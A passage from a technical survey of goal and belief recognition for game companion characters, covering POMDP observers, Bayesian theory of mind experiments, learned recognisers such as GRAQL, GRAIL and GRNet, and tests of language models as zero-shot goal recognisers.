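The walk north barely raises the probability that the player is heading for the mine, since a player heading for the port would probably have done the same. By then, the recogniser that assumed a fully informed player had given the mine a probability of 0.98. After the turn, by far the most likely explanation is that the player wanted the port all along and was wrong about the bridge, so the companion character should go to the port.

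This conclusion depends on the 0.7 chance that the player thought the bridge was open. If everyone in town had been talking about the closure, the observer might put that chance at only 0.1, and the mine would end up with a probability of 0.63. The conclusion changes when the chance falls below 0.25. Beliefs give the observer another way to explain any action, so it needs some independent information about what the player has had a chance to learn.

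The hidden Markov model also favoured the port after the turn, at 0.63, but about half of that probability came from histories in which the player had wanted the mine and changed goals. The POMDP gives a change of goal zero probability because its actor's goal is fixed, and the plain HMM cannot represent a discovery. Each model can explain the turn only by the mechanism it includes, so its confidence is not evidence about whether the other mechanism was involved.

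The place where the player turned helps the observer decide between the two readings. Watching the rest of the walk east doesn't help, because on both readings the player is now going to the port. The mine is four steps north, and the bridge comes into view after two. A player who discovers the closure turns there, while a change of mind could come after the first, second or third step. If those are equally likely, a turn after the second step favours discovery by three to one, and a longer path would make the ratio larger. A game can also check whether the bridge was ever on the player's screen, and if it wasn't, the player did not discover the closure.

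### Whether people reason this way

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) used a POMDP to model how people infer beliefs and desires together. Its test case closely resembles the turn at the bridge. A student leaves the office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch a film of this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and expected to find it round the corner, although the Mexican truck never appears.

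Sixteen participants watched animations like this one, with different buildings, trucks and paths. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially believed about the hidden spot. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. When the modelled student knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs. When the modelled student had beliefs but never updated them, they were 0.61 and 0.39. Baker and colleagues analysed 54 of the 78 animations, excluding those that stopped midway, because many participants had found them confusing.

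Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, analysed 73 scenarios and added other rival models:

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full POMDP model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
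| Rule based on the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Both papers describe 78 scenarios, five of them with no rational interpretation, and 16 participants. They may well report the same ratings, so they may not be independent confirmations. The 0.91 correlation for desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as "checks the far spot, then comes back". Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with people's desire ratings (0.07). A crude movement rule with ten fitted weights predicted beliefs as well as the POMDP did, though its predictions formed two clusters and missed the gradations in people's answers.

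The second experiment in the 2017 paper is more convincing, because it used the model for a task it wasn't designed for. Participants could no longer see the food carts and had to infer their locations from how somebody searched for them. They knew that this person liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. If the person looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and then returns north, people infer that the Burmese cart is in the north and a closed Afghan cart is in the west. If the west spot had held the Colombian cart, the person would have gone on to check the east. Over 19 such searches, the model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91. The movement rule reached only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. By the same reasoning, a companion with no map could guess from the player's turn that something was wrong with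 the bridge.

### Agents that model each other

The player in these models has beliefs about the world but none about the observer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi removed that restriction in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011; first published in 2005). In their *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, an agent is uncertain about the physical state and also about the other agent's model, which includes that agent's beliefs and what it is trying to achieve. Agent *i* at level *l* has a belief over the set

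IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1),

where S is the set of physical states and M(j, l − 1) is the set of possible models of agent *j*, one level down. At level 0, only the physical states remain. So a level-0 player has beliefs about the bridge, and a level-1 companion has beliefs about the bridge and about what the player thinks of it. A level-2 player also has beliefs about what the companion thinks, and might walk north just to mislead it. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) points out that the set can also include "subintentional" models, which predict the other agent's behaviour without giving it beliefs.

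In principle the nesting never stops, since each agent can have beliefs about the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on. A program can't compute with infinite nesting because there is no level at which to start. With a finite depth, it can solve ordinary POMDPs at level 0, use the solutions to predict the other agent at level 1, and work upwards. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that several properties that help in solving POMDPs also hold for this finite version. Greater depth still requires much more computation, however. If an agent considers ten different models of the other at every level, a level-3 agent may need solutions to 1,000 level-0 problems.

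Keyhole recognition can stop at one level of modelling. Baker and colleagues describe their 2017 observer as a level-1 model of a level-0 agent. Such an observer can't represent an agent that is thinking about the observer.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) saves time in a different way, by predicting the other agent as if it could see the whole state. This replaces the nested POMDPs with nested MDPs, and the time to solve them grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the *horizon*, the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The paper shows that this works well when the other agent's senses are good. It doesn't suit the bridge example, which depends on what the player couldn't see.

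### Players' beliefs and players' questions

Games deliberately hide information from players, so false beliefs are common in them. In *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*, Farrell and Ware (2020) infer such beliefs without a POMDP or probabilities. They use a narrative planner, a program that constructs stories in which every character has a reason for each action. Each character holds exactly one belief, true or false, on every matter. An action counts as explained if it starts a plan that would achieve one of the character's goals if the character's beliefs were true. The recogniser keeps the combinations of goals and beliefs that explain the most observed actions while adding the fewest unexplained ones. For example, wanting to reach the port would explain the walk north if the character thinks the bridge is open, but not if the character knows it is shut.

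They tried this on recordings of people in a police training simulation, in which an officer confronts a man armed with a knife. Players may not realise that they are safe behind the police car, that walking up to the man provokes him, or that pointing a gun at him does too. Combining what a player might or might not realise with the possible goals gave 48 candidates. Three raters watched 33 recordings and judged what each player had wanted and believed. At least two raters agreed on every point for 12 recordings, and the recogniser's list of candidates included their answer for eight of these. The lists averaged eight candidates, so random lists of that length would have included the answer for two recordings on average.

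The recogniser often misread players who ordered the man to surrender several times. They probably repeated the order because the simulation gave no clear sign that he had heard. The recogniser tracked their beliefs but wrongly assumed they knew the first order had worked, which made the later orders pointless under its model. As a result, a wish to kill the man often explained more of their actions than a wish for his surrender. The raters thought these players wanted him to surrender.

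A player may also want to find something out, which Siler and Ware call a *knowledge goal* in *Knowledge Goal Recognition for Interactive Narratives* (2023). In a POMDP, the actor goes to look at the bridge only if looking lowers the expected cost of reaching its destination, whereas an actor with a knowledge goal wants the answer itself. Siler and Ware represent what the game has revealed so far as a growing set of facts, and a knowledge goal is satisfied once that set answers a particular question, such as why a bandit stole a coin. A player who follows the bandit may want either the coin or the explanation, but one who kills him can take back the coin and may never learn why he took it.

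Their recogniser did badly in simulations of two extreme kinds of player. Optimists plan for whatever outcome suits them, and cautious players choose the actions most likely to succeed whatever the game does. A recogniser that assumed caution found only 33 per cent of the goals that would fit an optimist's actions, and one that assumed optimism found 2 per cent of those that would fit a cautious player's. Cautious players take longer, safer routes, and the recogniser for optimists rejected a goal at the first step that looked redundant. Adding knowledge goals to the list doesn't help much if the recogniser rejects them because the player's actions look inefficient.

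Shergadwala, Teng and Seif El-Nasr (2021) argue in *Can we infer player behavior tendencies from a player's decision-making data?* that game AI needs a theory of mind, the human ability to infer what others want and think. Their model infers "behaviour tendencies" in BoomTown, a game about mining gold, such as whether a player heads for the largest cluster of gold however much rock surrounds it or prefers gold on open ground. The model gives each feature of the surroundings a weight, turns the weighted sums into probabilities for the player's moves, and uses Bayes' rule to recover the weights. This worked on simulated players. But the model assumes that the player sees the whole map and knows the rules perfectly, so it infers preferences and leaves out false beliefs, the part of theory of mind that POMDPs were meant to supply.

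### When the observer is the POMDP agent

Most recognisers observe the actor continuously and without penalty. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) gave the observer a task besides recognition. The state of their POMDP combines the observer's situation, the actor's situation and the actor's goal. The observer can work on that other task, observe the actor, or commit to a guess about the actor's goal.

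In one test, the actor walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits for the observer to open it. At each step the observer can work, which earns 10 points; look, which loses 2; or open a door, which earns 100 if the actor is waiting there and loses 100 otherwise. The best policy is to work for the first few steps, because the actor's early position reveals little, then look, then go back to work if the actor is still walking. This policy, which goes without looking most of the time, scored 205 points on average, about 8 per cent less than the 223 scored by an observer that could see the actor without losing points. An observer that only worked scored 157, and one that only watched and opened doors scored 68. The actor in this test knows exactly where it is going and how to get there, so only the observer is uncertain.

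*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* drops the job and has the observer do nothing but find out the goal. The observer keeps a joint probability for the actor's position and goal, so it also learns from failing to see the actor. A companion that waits on the eastern road and sees nobody has some evidence that the player went north. The passive recogniser used for comparison treats the same moment as a missing observation and learns nothing. The tests took place on grids with three candidate goals and an observer that could see at most five squares ahead. These are the percentages of trials in which the true goal had a probability above one half at the end:

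| Observer | Small grid, actor starts close | Large grid, actor starts far away |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, passive recognition | 24 | 12 |
| Finds and follows the actor, passive recognition | 66 | 16 |
| Joint belief, heads for the actor's likeliest position | 82 | 60 |
| Joint belief, plans ahead by tree search | 82 | 30 |

Most of the gain comes from the joint belief. Planning ahead, which makes the observer a POMDP agent in the full sense, performed worse than a simple rule on the large grid. The search there looked only four steps ahead on average, and the researchers suspect that this was too short to reach a sighting of the actor.

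A helper also has reason to reduce its uncertainty. Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2012), in *POMCoP*, built a sidekick for a cooperative pursuit game that plans over its beliefs about what the human player intends. It can ask a question or wait to see what the player does in order to gain information. CAPIR, the ghost-chasing helper, had no reason to ask. In the bridge example, suppose the companion gains 10 points for being in the right place and loses 1 for asking a question. If the port has a probability of 0.69, going straight there earns an expected 6.9 points and asking first earns 9. Asking stops being worthwhile only once the probability of one goal passes 0.9. Saborío and Hertzberg (2024), in *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning*, take a similar approach to a robot that helps an industrial worker, where distractions and noisy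 observations obscure what the worker intends.

### What planning over beliefs costs

An MDP planner needs one value for each state, whereas a POMDP planner needs one for each belief state. Even a single bridge gives infinitely many belief states, since p can be any number between 0 and 1. Starting from one known belief, the number of possible beliefs can still grow quickly, because every action can lead to a different belief for each percept. Ramírez and Geffner's kitchen has 29 actions and 32 percepts, so as many as 928 beliefs could follow the first one, about 860,000 after two steps and 800 million after three. Macindoe, in *Assistant Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (2012), calls optimal planning of this kind with a human partner "deeply intractable" and notes that games, with their huge state spaces and long horizons, are particularly hard.

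All the systems here therefore use approximate solutions. The planner behind Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser simulates repeated runs and improves its values only for the beliefs it reaches in them. In 2011, Baker and colleagues computed values on a fixed grid of beliefs. They also allowed seven levels of preference for each of three trucks, which makes 343 combinations, each a separate POMDP. Amato and Baisero used SARSOP, a solver that concentrates on the beliefs a good policy would reach, and it failed at about 6,000 states.

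That limit seems inconsistent with the kitchen problem, which has 69,120 states and took ten seconds. The solvers and problems differ, but the number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. The actor in the kitchen starts out unsure between only 16 states, and every cupboard it opens narrows them down. In a game, a small map full of hidden moving enemies may be harder to handle than a large map where the player is unsure only about a few closed doors.

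Online planners search ahead from the current belief, take one action, observe the result and search again, instead of solving the whole problem. Amato and Baisero expected online planning to handle problems orders of magnitude larger than theirs. It can handle more states, but it can still fail when the horizon is long, as the tree search on the large grid showed.

Recognising a POMDP actor's goal has an advantage over planning for a POMDP observer because much of the work doesn't depend on what the player does. A game can compute the values for each goal before play starts. After that step, Ramírez and Geffner's program took 25 to 95 seconds to solve each recognition problem, simulating 10,000 actors per goal. The player would be far along the eastern road by then. But the simulated actors depend only on the goal and the initial belief, so a game could also store their runs in advance,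 and the companion would only have to check which runs match the player's behaviour.

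## Recognisers learned from data, and language models

A POMDP recogniser needs a map, a model of what the actor can see and an assumption about how the actor chooses. A recogniser that learns from examples of behaviour can do without some of these. For instance, its designer does not have to specify that the actor is rational or knows about the bridge. But it treats each new actor as if they were one of the actors in its examples, acting in the same circumstances.

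Suppose a game has recorded 1,000 trips to the mine and 1,000 to the port, and the mine-bound players behaved as in the bridge table. Then 54 of them bought a rope, walked north and then walked east. If the bridge was shut throughout, 200 port-bound players bought a rope, 100 of those walked north, and 90 of those turned east when they saw the bridge. A recogniser that counts matching trips gives the mine a probability of 54/144, or 0.38. The Bayesian network reached the same figure, but only after a designer thought to add a node for the closed bridge.

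If the bridge was open throughout, nearly all the port-bound players who walked north would have crossed it. If only one turned back, the mine's probability is 54/55, or 0.98. The program is the same in both cases, and its output does not show which recordings it learned from.

### Classifiers and policies

A *classifier* learns to map an observation sequence directly to a goal, so it needs training sequences labelled with the correct goals. It also learns the priors in its training data. If two-thirds of the recorded trips went to the mine, it will favour the mine.

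The alternative is to learn a policy for each goal and check which policy best fits the observed actions. The policies take the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the observer can still choose the priors.

### Crystal Island

Researchers at North Carolina State University tried a series of classifiers on Crystal Island, a game that teaches microbiology to schoolchildren. The player visits a research camp and has to find out what is making people there sick. Ha, Rowe and colleagues (2011), in *Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games*, recorded 153 pupils and excluded 16 who had incomplete data or had played before. The rest took 77,182 actions and achieved 893 goals, or about 86 actions per goal. There were seven kinds of goal, such as speaking to the camp's cook or testing contaminated food.

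The game gives players only the overall task of solving the mystery. A player may wander into the dining hall with nothing in mind, notice the cook and decide to start a conversation, so the action produces the goal as well as the other way round. A Bayesian network cannot have arrows in both directions between two nodes. Ha and colleagues therefore used a *Markov logic network*, whose links have no direction. It consists of logical rules with weights, and gives a complete set of facts *x* the probability

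P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which rule *i* holds, wᵢ is the weight of that rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. One rule links an action at a certain stage of the story to a goal. Breaking it makes *x* less probable without making it impossible. The only strict rule is that each action has exactly one goal.

The rules also keep the model small. The data contain 19 types of action, 39 locations and 16 stages of the story, so a plain hidden Markov model would need 11,856 observation symbols, most of them rare. The Markov logic network needed 74 symbols and 13 rules.

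It identified the goal for 48.4 per cent of actions. Always guessing the most common goal scored 26.6 per cent, a model that used only the current action scored 39.6, and one that also used the previous action scored 33.0. Adding the previous action probably lowered the score because most pairs of actions were too rare to learn from.

These percentages depend on how Ha and colleagues labelled the data. They labelled every action with the next goal the player achieved. If the player in the bridge example had set out for the mine, given up and gone to the port, all three actions would count as port-bound. A recogniser trained on such labels learns to predict where players end up, which is useful to a companion character that has to be there. However, the labels cannot represent a change of mind.

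Recurrent neural networks came next. They read the actions one at a time and update a running summary of them. The *long short-term memory* (LSTM) version learns what to keep in that summary and what to drop, so it can keep a rope in the summary for as long as the rope matters, whereas a hidden Markov model loses past information at a fixed rate. *Robust Player Plan Recognition in Digital Games with Multi-Task Multi-Label Learning* (Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2022) reports in its survey of earlier work that LSTMs beat Markov logic networks and several other models on open-world games in studies from 2016 and 2017.

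Goslen and colleagues also changed the source of the labels. In their version of Crystal Island, they asked 144 pupils to build plans on screen by dragging blocks, choosing from 20 goals and 55 actions. The labels recorded what players said they intended, and a player could have several goals at once. The researchers grouped the goals into five categories and the planned actions into four clusters, then compared separate LSTMs for goals and actions with a *multi-task* network that learned to predict both.

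The researchers measured performance by the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that the model predicts), and averaged it over the categories. The separate and multi-task networks both scored 0.42 on goals. On planned actions, the multi-task network scored 0.42 and the separate one 0.40. When the researchers removed plans that the player had already completed, the scores rose to 0.45 for goals and 0.43 for actions. This changed the test labels as well as the training labels, so some of the gain may come from an easier test.

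The 2022 scores can't be meaningfully compared with the 2011 ones, because the goals, labels and measures all differ. Stated plans can also mislead, because players forget to update them. Someone who opens the planning tool only at the end of a session attaches one plan to everything they did before, and a recogniser trained on such data learns false links between actions and plans.

### Learning a policy for each goal

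No player has to label anything in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, by Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022). In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions in a simulated environment and learns from rewards which ones work. Their recogniser, GRAQL, learns a separate table Q_G for each goal *G*. The entry Q_G(s, a) estimates the future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, when reaching the goal earns 100 and each step of delay reduces this by a tenth. The simplest of their three scores adds up the entries for the observed actions:

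MaxUtil(G, O) = Σᵢ Q_G(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The recogniser chooses the goal with the highest total. This score is biased towards goals the player has been near, because entries are larger near a goal. In the bridge example, the player spends the early part of the trip near the mine. With the distances from the planning example and a fully learned table, the two steps north, two steps back and one step east add up to 351 for the mine and 203 for the port. The port overtakes the mine only at the seventh of the eight steps along the eastern road. A score that compares each action with its alternatives in the same state would not have this bias.

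Amado and colleagues offer two such scores. Both first turn the table into a policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state. One score, *divergence point*, finds the first observed action to which the policy gives a probability of at most 0.1. A later divergence means a better fit. The other adapts KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. (As printed, that formula favours actions with a probability of about 0.37 over certain ones, so it ranks goals sensibly only where no action is very probable.)

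The GRAQL experiments covered three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and moving around a grid. Each domain had ten problems with four candidate goals per problem, and varying the observations gave 210 test cases. The reported "accuracy" also counts correctly rejected goals, so a recogniser that always picked one wrong goal out of four would score 50 per cent. Precision and recall are more informative. With a tenth of the actions observed, the KL score had a precision of 0.80 to 0.90 across the three domains, compared with 0.25 to 0.42 for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 planning method. The planning method had higher recall, 0.90 to 1.00 against 0.80 to 0.90, because it often returned several tied goals.

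In another test, the researchers inserted two bad actions into each plan and then let the actor find its way back. This closely resembles the walk to the bridge and back, although the researchers call it "noise", a term Masters and Vered criticised as ambiguous. MaxUtil did best on blocks and the Tower of Hanoi, with F-scores of 0.95 and 0.98 against the planner's 0.81 and 0.61. On the grid, which is the setting closest to the bridge example, the planner scored 0.77, KL 0.70 and MaxUtil 0.60, so learning a policy did not help with detours there.

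The main practical gain is speed, because GRAQL does nearly all its computing beforehand and then only looks up the observed actions. But its tables need an entry for every state, so GRAQL cannot handle a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* presents DRACO, which replaces each table with a neural network. DRACO scores a goal by the average gap between the observed actions and those the network's policy would take. One version divides the gap by the policy's spread, so a deviation counts for less where the policy varies a lot.

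GRAQL and DRACO learn from a program's trial and error, without any observations of the actor during training. They don't need a hand-written description of what actions do, but they still assume that the actor pursues the designer's reward efficiently.

### Learning the actor's habits

Someone who always walks to the grocery by way of the park is behaving sensibly if the two routes are equally long. If this person sets off in the other direction, that is evidence against the grocery, but an observer that considers only distances will miss it. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) open *GRAIL* with this example. Their recogniser learns from demonstrations by an actor whose goal is known, the remedy that Shah and colleagues tested for actors with unknown biases. It uses *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, and trains one policy π_G per goal. The score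 for a goal is

S(G) = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_G(sₜ) − aₜ‖²,

the average squared difference between what the policy would do and what the actor did, over *T* steps, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

Elhadad and colleagues tried three imitation learning methods. *Behavioural cloning* learns directly which action the demonstrator took in each state. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, are adversarial. They train a second network to tell the imitation from the real demonstrations, and improve the policy until that network can no longer tell them apart.

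To test biased actors, the researchers put one goal in the north-east of a small grid and another in the south-east. They made the actor always go north first when heading for the north-eastern goal and east first when heading for the south-eastern one, so that its first move revealed the goal. A habit that was the same for both goals would not help an observer tell them apart. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly after 20 to 40 per cent of the path, while GRAQL's F-score stayed between 0.3 and 0.5, roughly what guessing would give.

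They also tested actors that took the shortest path and "suboptimal" ones that made needless turns on the spot before every move. With six candidate goals, the F-scores were:

| Actor | Path observed | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Optimal | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Suboptimal | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Suboptimal | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

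Imitation has a clear advantage when the actor is suboptimal. When the actor was optimal, behavioural cloning did worse than GRAQL, and the adversarial methods also did worse than GRAQL when there were only two or four goals and a tenth of the path was observed. Each goal had only seven demonstrations for training and three for testing, and many scores varied widely between runs.

In a test with a simulated robot arm and four goals, the researchers gave the recognisers only 2 per cent of each movement. Behavioural cloning did best at every level of random error in the arm's actions, and its F-score exceeded DRACO's by up to about 0.4.

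In all these tests, the demonstrations came from the same kind of actor as the test behaviour. A game would have to collect demonstrations from its players, and Gold's experiment suggested that beginners have not yet developed a style worth learning. A companion using a policy learned from a player who likes the park could also misjudge a player who avoids it.

### When the list of goals changes

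If the designers of Crystal Island add an eighth goal, the 2011 classifier needs new labels and new training. GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL need at least another policy. GRNet, which Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022) present in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, avoids some of this work by predicting the facts that make up a goal. In a world of 22 blocks there are 506 possible facts, such as "block C is on block B". An LSTM reads the names of the observed actions and gives each fact a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be in the actor's goal. The score for a candidate is the sum of the values for its facts:

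score(G) = Σ_{f ∈ G} o_f.

In the paper's example, the network gives "C on B" a value of 1.000 and "F on C" a value of 0.017, so a goal with these two facts scores 1.017, while a rival goal scores 0.003. The network needs no retraining for a new list of candidate goals if the list uses facts and actions from the training set. But because a goal's score is a sum over its facts, adding a fact can never lower it. If the candidates were "visit the port" and "visit the port and the mine", the longer goal would always score at least as high.

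Chiari and colleagues trained a network, called GRNet, for each of six planning domains on 55,000 examples from an automated planner. They compared GRNet with a landmark recogniser, which counts how many of each goal's necessary steps the actor has completed. With 30 per cent of the actions observed, GRNet was right in 53 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the domain, and the landmark recogniser in 39 to 69 per cent. With 70 per cent observed, the ranges were 83 to 96 per cent for GRNet and 76 to 90 per cent for the landmark recogniser. GRNet took 0.06 seconds per problem on average, about a twentieth of the landmark recogniser's time.

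GRNet needs many training examples, however. In a satellite domain, its accuracy fell below 40 per cent when the researchers used a fifth of the training set. And because planners generated both the training and the test plans, the results don't show how well GRNet would recognise the goals of players who wander.

*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) treats changing goals as part of the problem. It divides the work into learning the environment, adapting to a new list of goals, and inferring the goal from observations. A recogniser may have to repeat the last two steps many times. The aim is to reduce the computation needed for adaptation by doing more of the work at the start.

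One way to do this is to learn when two paths lead to the same place. *GRAML* trains a network on pairs of observation sequences, some with the same goal and some with different ones. The network turns each sequence into a list of numbers, *v*, and the similarity of two sequences is

exp(−Σᵢ |vᵢ − v′ᵢ|).

Sequences with identical numbers have a similarity of 1, and a total difference of 3 lowers it to 0.05. A designer would add a farm to the bridge example by giving the recogniser at least one example of a walk to it. The recogniser then returns the goal whose examples are most similar, on average, to the player's walk. A planner or a learned policy can generate an example if none is available.

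Another way is to train a single *goal-conditioned* policy that takes the goal as an input. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) did this for a simulated ball in a maze of four rooms. After about two million training updates, the policy was good at reaching almost any point. A policy trained for one goal learned its task in about 300,000 updates in one run but had not learned it after two million in another. Rewards were rare, so success depended partly on luck. This comparison measures how well the policies reach goals, which is a different skill from recognising them.

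Shamir and colleagues compared recognition accuracy in four simulated environments. These are the percentages correct after the first half of the actor's path:

| Environment | DRACO, new policy for each goal | DRACO, one policy for all goals | GRAML, examples supplied or planned | GRAML, examples from one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 86 | 84 | 95 | 98 |
| Parking a car | 95 | 54 | 88 | 62 |
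| Maze with four rooms | 79 | 22 | 80 | 74 |
| Maze with an obstacle | 81 | 26 | 42 | 52 |

Using one policy for all goals worked for the robot arm, but in the mazes its accuracy was close to guessing among the five or so candidates, even when the recogniser saw the whole path. The policy may have needed more than its million steps of training. But GRAML did much better in the same mazes with example paths from a goal-conditioned policy, so the way DRACO compares actions with the policy may also be part of the problem. Retraining for every new goal still gives the most dependable results in this comparison, but it causes the delay that the newer methods were meant to remove.

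All these methods still need a list that includes the actor's real goal, and Elhadad and colleagues leave the discovery of new goals to future work.

### Language models as recognisers

A large language model needs no training for a new list of goals, because the list is part of the text it reads. It draws on its training text, which includes a great deal about what people do and why. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, tested how well such models recognise goals in four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples and no extra training.

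Each prompt contained a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to one, and return the goal or goals tied for the highest. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if the true goal was among those returned. A model could therefore raise its accuracy by returning a long list, so they also calculated precision, which gives full credit for returning the true goal alone, half for returning it with one other, and so on. These are the averages over all four domains, with accuracy and precision in per cent:

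| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% seen | Goals returned | Precision | Accuracy, all seen | Goals returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 | 1.3 | 39.4 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 4.9 | 27.6 | 96.9 | 1.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 78.5 | 1.3 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 44.8 | 1.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 23.9 |

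With a tenth of the actions seen, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, includes the true goal in its answer much more often than landmark counting does, largely because it returns more goals. It returned 4.9 goals on average from lists of about 14, and a random choice of that many would include the true goal about a third of the time. Landmark counting returned 1.3 goals and had the higher precision. In Pereira and colleagues' tests with blocks, landmark counting with a wider margin reached 86 per cent accuracy by returning 8.9 goals, whereas GPT-OSS reached 63 per cent with 6.6 on similar problems.

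The results with every action seen are better evidence of ability, because all the recognisers then returned short lists. GPT-OSS nearly matched landmark counting in accuracy and had slightly higher precision. GPT-4o was no more accurate than it had been with a tenth of the actions. GPT-5.4 improved, but it found the true goal only 54 per cent of the time on the dock problems, where plans average about 52 actions. GPT-OSS and landmark counting each found it 93 per cent of the time on those problems.

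Surprisingly, GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the test, did worse than a small open model. Part of the reason may be how much each model wrote before it answered. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) per problem, not much more than GPT-4o's 900, while GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that did not reason privately had to give its scores before working through the problem. The researchers suggest reversing the order as a next step.

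GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its own scores, for example by stating that no candidate goal included a certain block when several did. The model also tended to favour the first goal on the list. In its explanations, GPT-5.4 sometimes worked out the wrong final stack of blocks even when it had every action. Qwen often returned nothing.

Some of the errors come from the prompt, which did not say that actions might be missing and might have misled a human reader too. When a block seemed to move without being picked up, Qwen sometimes labelled the sequence impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score for that reason.

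These figures come from four models tested with one prompt, and newer models may do much better. The test also kept the ordinary names of actions and objects, so it does not show how much the models relied on familiar words. Earlier studies found that language models planned much worse when researchers replaced those names with meaningless ones.

Speed is another obstacle for games. Landmark counting took about three seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 about 16, and GPT-OSS around two minutes on the researchers' own computer. GPT-5.4 also cost about two cents per problem, which adds up if a game companion queries it again after every move.

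The observed actions in these domains came from plans that led to the goal, with no false beliefs or changes of mind, so they don't test cases like the bridge example. A language model told in plain words that the player turned back within sight of a closed bridge might well suggest that the player had just discovered the closure, even if no designer had prepared for that explanation. GPT-4o's failure to improve with ten times the evidence is a reason to check whether a model would also give that explanation a sensible probability.

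## Mistaken, deceptive and cooperating agents

Each problem in the language-model test had a single actor following a plan that led to its goal. Players in games also make mistakes, bluff and divide tasks, so a recogniser designed for one honest, efficient actor can fail.

### When one mistake rules out the right goal

A recogniser that assumes efficient behaviour treats every wasted step as evidence against a goal, and some recognisers discard a goal after a single wrong turn. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) uses such a rule to save computing time. The program measures the angle between the actor's latest movement and the path the program had planned to each goal, and discards any goal for which the angle is too large. In the bridge example, with a threshold just under 90 degrees, it would discard the port when the player walked north and the mine when the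 player turned round, leaving no goals.

Giving unlikely goals a small probability instead of dropping them doesn't help if the mistake is permanent. For example, a maze might have a gem behind two locked doors, with keys that each work only once. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, then gets stuck at the second. People who watch this conclude that the player wanted that gem. But no plan that includes the observed actions can reach the gem, so Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser gives it a probability of zero.

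### An actor that plans a few steps at a time

The maze comes from Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, who explain such mistakes by limits on the actor's planning. Their actor searches for a plan only until it has examined a certain number of states. It carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The number of states varies at random, and so does the order of the search. The actor examines state *s* next with probability

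P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, G) / γ),

where f(s, G) is the cost of getting to *s* plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and γ sets how erratic the search is. In the maze, the estimate ignores locked doors. An actor that searches only a little way ahead may therefore head straight for the nearest door and waste its key.

A noisily rational actor's errors are independent from step to step, whereas this actor can make one error and follow it for several steps. Suppose a player heading for the port goes wrong with probability 0.05. The chance of two wrong steps in a row is 0.05², or 0.0025, if the errors are in single steps, but 0.05 if the error is in a two-step plan, because the second step follows from the first. When errors are in plans, a short detour in a consistent direction is therefore much weaker evidence that the player isn't heading for the port.

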